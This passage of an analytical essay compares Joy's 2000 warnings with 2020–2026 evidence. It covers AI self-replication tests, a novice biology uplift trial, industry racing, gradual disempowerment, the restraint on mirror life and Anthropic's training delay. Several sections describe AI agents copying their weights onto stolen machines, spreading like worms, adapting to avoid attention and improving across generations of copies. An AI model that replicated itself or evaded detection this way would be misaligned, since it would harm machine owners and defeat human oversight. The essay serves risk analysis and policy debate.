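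An AI that steals its hardware pays nothing to set up or run a copy, and the formula no longer helps. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour, one would become nearly 17 million in a day. The copies would run out of machines to take long before that, much as Drexler's assemblers would run out of supplies. The worm that Guan and colleagues built spread from one machine to about 21 in a week on a small network full of known weaknesses, which is equivalent to doubling about every day and a half. Zhou and Freeman also expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to a million in two months, provided it could find that many it could enter.

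### Where the comparison with grey goo holds

Like Freitas's hot nanomachines, AI replicators produce detectable signs. They move very large files, keep GPUs unusually busy and scan networks for new targets. These signs are harder to pick out than an unexplained hot spot in a forest, because companies that use AI also move large models and run GPUs all day for legitimate reasons.

The value of early detection also depends on whether a replicator pays for its hardware or steals it. In the example with a $2 profit, a copy needs 150 days to pay for one successor, so the population will shrink if people find and remove copies within 150 days on average. A worm that steals its machines could leave a successor within an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, and by then one copy could have made many more if it had enough targets. Identity checks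 and monitoring by cloud companies could therefore do much to limit replicators that pay, but defending against those that steal requires better security on the machines.

The resource limits on self-replicating nanomachines also apply well to AI systems that copy themselves. An AI can't turn an ordinary office computer into one with a GPU, so all its copies have to share the computers that people have built, and building more takes factories. The owner of an infected computer can also recover it by erasing it, which isn't possible with a forest that nanomachines have consumed.

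The idea of a replicator that blindly consumes whatever it touches carries over badly to AI. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A system that can change its method might also avoid attention when people are looking for it, or leave a well-guarded network alone. A calculation like Freitas's therefore gives at most an upper limit for an AI worm.

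Random mutation is also a poor guide to how AI systems change as they are copied. Computers can check that a copied file matches the original exactly, so the weights need not drift from one generation to the next. When small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies of themselves, Nolan reports, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Because later copies start with what earlier ones learned, improvement doesn't depend on helpful copying errors. The encryption that the Foresight Guidelines called for would not prevent this kind of improvement.

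Defenders can use the same abilities. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses, which would make it a software version of Drexler's active shield. Joy's autoimmune objection is weaker here, because an owner can run such a program on one network, watch what it does and restore the machines from a backup if it goes wrong.

Freitas's machines would probably either consume the biosphere or be destroyed by a defence, but a software replicator might survive at a low level for years on old devices that nobody updates. The Anthropic researchers quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) want to make systems harder for such replicators to infect, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

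## Joy's claims about small groups, commerce and stopping, checked against 2020 to 2026

Joy thought that individuals and small groups would soon be able to cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. An AI model that copies itself onto a rented computer seems to support this claim. He also expected companies to compete to develop the dangerous technologies, worried that people would gradually come to depend on machines, and hoped that people could agree to stop developing the technologies. There is now some evidence on all four points.

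### Training a model and downloading one

Training a leading AI model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few companies and governments can afford. It costs little to copy a finished model or rent a computer that can run a small one. Joy was therefore wrong about the resources needed to make advanced AI, but largely right about those needed to use it once a developer has published the weights.

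Joy wrote that the United States abandoned biological weapons partly because they take enormous effort to create but very little to copy. That reasoning fits this situation better, because the same is true of open-weight models. Someone can download a model without understanding how it works, just as the visitors to Mario's website didn't understand their malicious programs, so "knowledge" isn't quite the right word for what spreads.

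If a company doesn't release its model's weights, customers can use the model only through the company's servers, where the company can refuse requests or close accounts. To avoid those controls, a small group has to steal the weights or wait for an open model to catch up, and the wait may be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Several Chinese developers, including the makers of Qwen and GLM-5.2, publish their weights.

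### Novices in a laboratory

When Joy considered biology, he thought of the molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who makes a contagious disease to avenge his murdered family. He remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. This remark fits poorly with his claim about knowledge, because it assumes that a clever and determined man without the right training would have failed. If AI could supply the training, the lack of it would no longer protect people.

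Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models could help novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Both groups received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

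The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

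AI made no significant difference to the main measure, but the trial could easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had got that far.

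The AI models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Their instructions for assembling DNA were worse, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials, and novices had no way to recognize the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because careful handling is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

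Both groups did badly, which matters more for Joy's claim than the difference between them. All 153 participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the published knowledge on the internet, but 144 didn't complete the central tasks because they lacked practice, which is hard to get online.

This is only limited reassurance. Nine people succeeded in eight weeks without a teacher. They didn't show that they could run a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025, and better ones should make fewer of the mistakes with sequences that held people back. The trial is also weak evidence about people who already have the skill, like the person in Herbert's novel. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more than novices because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better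 question.

### Competition and self-regulation

Joy's forecast about commerce has held up much better. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

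Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed about the race but not about who should oversee it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning, preparing to go public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He thought that a handful of companies competing for customers and investors, with no outside constraint, was "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A company about to seek money from investors will find it hard to give up much of its lead, though Amodei's interests don't make his warning false, and he had asked for regulation.

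The American government has mostly left AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

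Joy also warned that inspectors would struggle to separate military work from commercial work. With AI, the two often use the same model. One comment published with the employees' statement mentions tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. A bank can use that ability to repair its own systems, and an army can use it to break into somebody else's. An inspector who found the model on a company's servers would learn little about how its owner intended to use it. Governments have reason to treat such a model as a strategic asset either way, which is one reason Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls.

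Joy proposed letting inspectors into companies while protecting the companies' secrets. Something like this has begun on a small scale. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has started working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have roughly an employee's access and can check whether a company does what it claims. He wants the law to require them at every leading company, and the White House accord recommended similar steps. But these evaluators are there by invitation, whereas Joy wanted inspections that countries could not refuse.

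Joy's claims about commerce and small groups are in tension. If knowledge alone were enough to build the most capable AI, an agreement among six companies would accomplish very little, because thousands of other groups could ignore it. But the expense of training has kept the number of leading developers small enough for them to negotiate with each other. That makes stopping AI development, or at least slowing it, more practical than it would have been in the world Joy expected.

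### Dependence without a takeover

In the passage by Kaczynski that troubled Joy, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by slowly eroding people's influence over the systems that society depends on. They argue that this could happen through present trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in AI ability or a hostile machine.

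In his main branch, Kaczynski attributes the loss of control to complexity. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on how economies and governments have always needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives institutions a reason to look after them. If machines do those jobs better, that reason weakens, as Drexler and Kaczynski had both seen.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Complexity is less of a threat if enough people keep the skills to run things themselves, but skills do much less to protect people's bargaining power. A country could train excellent pilots, accountants and soldiers and still find that nobody needed to hire them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore ask for international coordination and regulation, along with research into strengthening human influence.

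*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption may not hold, because people who are losing their jobs and influence can still vote, strike and sue for some time, and a government that fears unrest might slow the technology down. It is harder to say whether they would act early enough, because each step can look like an improvement to the people taking it.

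Nobody has shown that society as a whole could no longer switch off its AI systems. Most organisations managed without them a few years ago, so doing without them now would be expensive but far from suicide. AI research is the field to watch for such dependence. Amodei writes that companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make their chips work more efficiently. In the extreme form of this work, a model would build its successor, and that model would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may be capable of this in the near future and that allowing it would be dangerous. The employees who signed the July statement saw a real risk of AI advancing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it.

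This resembles Kaczynski's first branch quite closely, except that he imagined people drifting without noticing. Many of the researchers have noticed and asked for help, but they continue, partly because their competitors do.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet built (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Joy had also proposed giving up a technology before anyone had built it, and most of the people who replied to him thought the proposal looked hopeless.

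Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules together. A laboratory might eventually assemble one.

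The danger is that immune systems detect bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would often not fit. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, and other predators might be unable to digest it. It could still find food, since some nutrients have no handedness and ordinary bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out fatal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis uncertain and said most of them had been sceptical at first.

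A mirror bacterium is the nearest thing in current science to Drexler's tough, omnivorous "bacteria", and the scientists considered much the same safeguards as the nanotechnologists had. One was to make the organism depend on a molecule that doesn't exist in nature, like the artificial "vitamin" in the Foresight Guidelines. They judged this insufficient because the organism might evolve to survive without the molecule, someone might make a mistake, and once a safe version existed, somebody could remove the safeguard comparatively easily. They also doubted that any defence could protect whole ecosystems, because nobody could deploy mirror antibiotics or resistant crops everywhere.

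The remedy the scientists recommended is closer to Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment than to Joy's. They wanted funders and governments to refuse research that aims to create a mirror organism, and to prevent anyone from making certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. They wanted no new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, or on most research on building ordinary cells from scratch. Joy had wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself, whereas the scientists sought to limit what people make and published their reasoning in detail.

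Some of the signatories had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. George Church, whose idea for controlling DNA synthesisers Hughes had taken up in 2007, also signed. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism by July 2026. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects in the area, some as recently as 2019.

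This is a success for relinquishment, though an easy one so far. Experts told Ireland that creating mirror life would take another 10 to 30 years even if somebody were trying, so the scientists have given up an ambition rather than a working technology. Nobody can be sure there is no secret project. The United Nations' scientific advisory board has warned that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could allow more people to attempt the rest. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026.

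They also have to decide exactly where to draw the line. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science-diplomacy foundation, argued at a 2026 meeting in Geneva for a few clear, narrow prohibitions over a global framework that tries to anticipate every danger. Narrow rules leave useful research alone, but they also let people make progress on both mirror molecules and synthetic cells until only a short step remains, which some experts fear.

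### From a six-month pause to a six-week delay

AI researchers and their critics have called for restraint too, with much less effect. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own new AI company four months later. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, but development continued.

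In July 2026, the 1,386 employees asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, in case people needed them. Amodei's September essay argued for actually slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably.

On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve later ones.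 Amodei suggested that a law might set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days for everyone.

Amodei still rejected Joy's remedy, calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Max More had made versions of the first two arguments in 2000. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

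The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) published the group's median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate the effect on superintelligence, so their figures don't independently confirm the group's estimates.

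| Measure | Estimated delay (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks later | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | not given |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work | 126 days |

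Lifland thought the estimate of 2 to 3 days was slightly too low, but even a slightly higher figure would be a surprisingly small gain from six weeks. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so a run that starts late can begin with better methods.

Waiting periods lose much of their force for a similar reason, which is that researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs them only

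*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of progress. Suppose the new model makes research 25% faster. A 14-day wait then costs 2.8 days and a 60-day wait costs 12. The losses add up over several generations of models, and they grow if each model is a bigger improvement on the one before. But the delay is much shorter than the wait unless the new model is enormously better than the old one.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast, since six weeks can be a large share of one company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay also has benefits beyond the added days, because Anthropic meant to use the time for security and alignment, and better protection for the weights is useful whenever dangerous AI arrives.

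By Amodei's own standard, however, the proposals are too weak. Gould and Bostock quote his view that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait at every company would fall well short of that. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September essay to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the slower speed in his comparison from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour.

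Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. If a year is enough, the United States could slow down by itself and use up its 6-to-12-month lead over China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead allows, so a slowdown would need China's agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China's government proved determined to race regardless, the group would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei also wants talks with China and welcomes a new hotline for reporting incidents, but he doesn't make a slowdown at home depend on the talks.

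### Why restraint was easier in biology

The most obvious difference between mirror bacteria and AI is what people would have to give up, which was More's objection to Joy. They would lose almost nothing by giving up mirror bacteria, because Adamala and colleagues could think of few uses for them and other methods can supply the same drugs. AI already earns its developers a great deal of money, and its supporters expect it to cure diseases. Someone who thinks the two are equally dangerous could therefore reasonably accept a ban on mirror life long before a ban on AI.

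Rivalry between countries also affects mirror life and AI differently. A mirror bacterium would be as likely to kill people in the country that made it as people anywhere else, so each country is better off not making one, whatever its rivals do. A government that believes it can control advanced AI may prefer that everyone stop, but if others continue, it will want to continue too. An agreement on AI therefore needs a way to check that everyone keeps it. The scientists who gave up on mirror life mostly needed to be convinced that it was dangerous, and they could then decide for themselves to stop, and funders could follow.

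It also helps that there is a clear boundary between a mirror cell and the work that comes before it. Biologists can work on mirror drugs for years without making a mirror cell, and funders can name the components that would bring somebody close. Superintelligence has no such boundary. Each model is a somewhat better version of a product already on sale, and Amodei describes AI's contribution to AI research as a broad spectrum on which somebody must find a principled place to draw a line. The statement of October 2025 tried to avoid this problem by calling for a prohibition only on a system that doesn't exist yet. But the ordinary work of AI companies leads towards that system, while ordinary work on mirror drugs stops well short of a living cell.

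It also helped that the biologists spoke up at least a decade early, before any customers, employees or shareholders depended on mirror life. Joy spoke up early too, but his warning covered three broad fields, and in 2000 nobody could have said which lines of AI research to stop.

AI would be easier to restrain than mirror bacteria in one respect, because the data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide. If costs fall, as the UN's advisers predict, a single laboratory that looks like any other could eventually be able to make a mirror bacterium.
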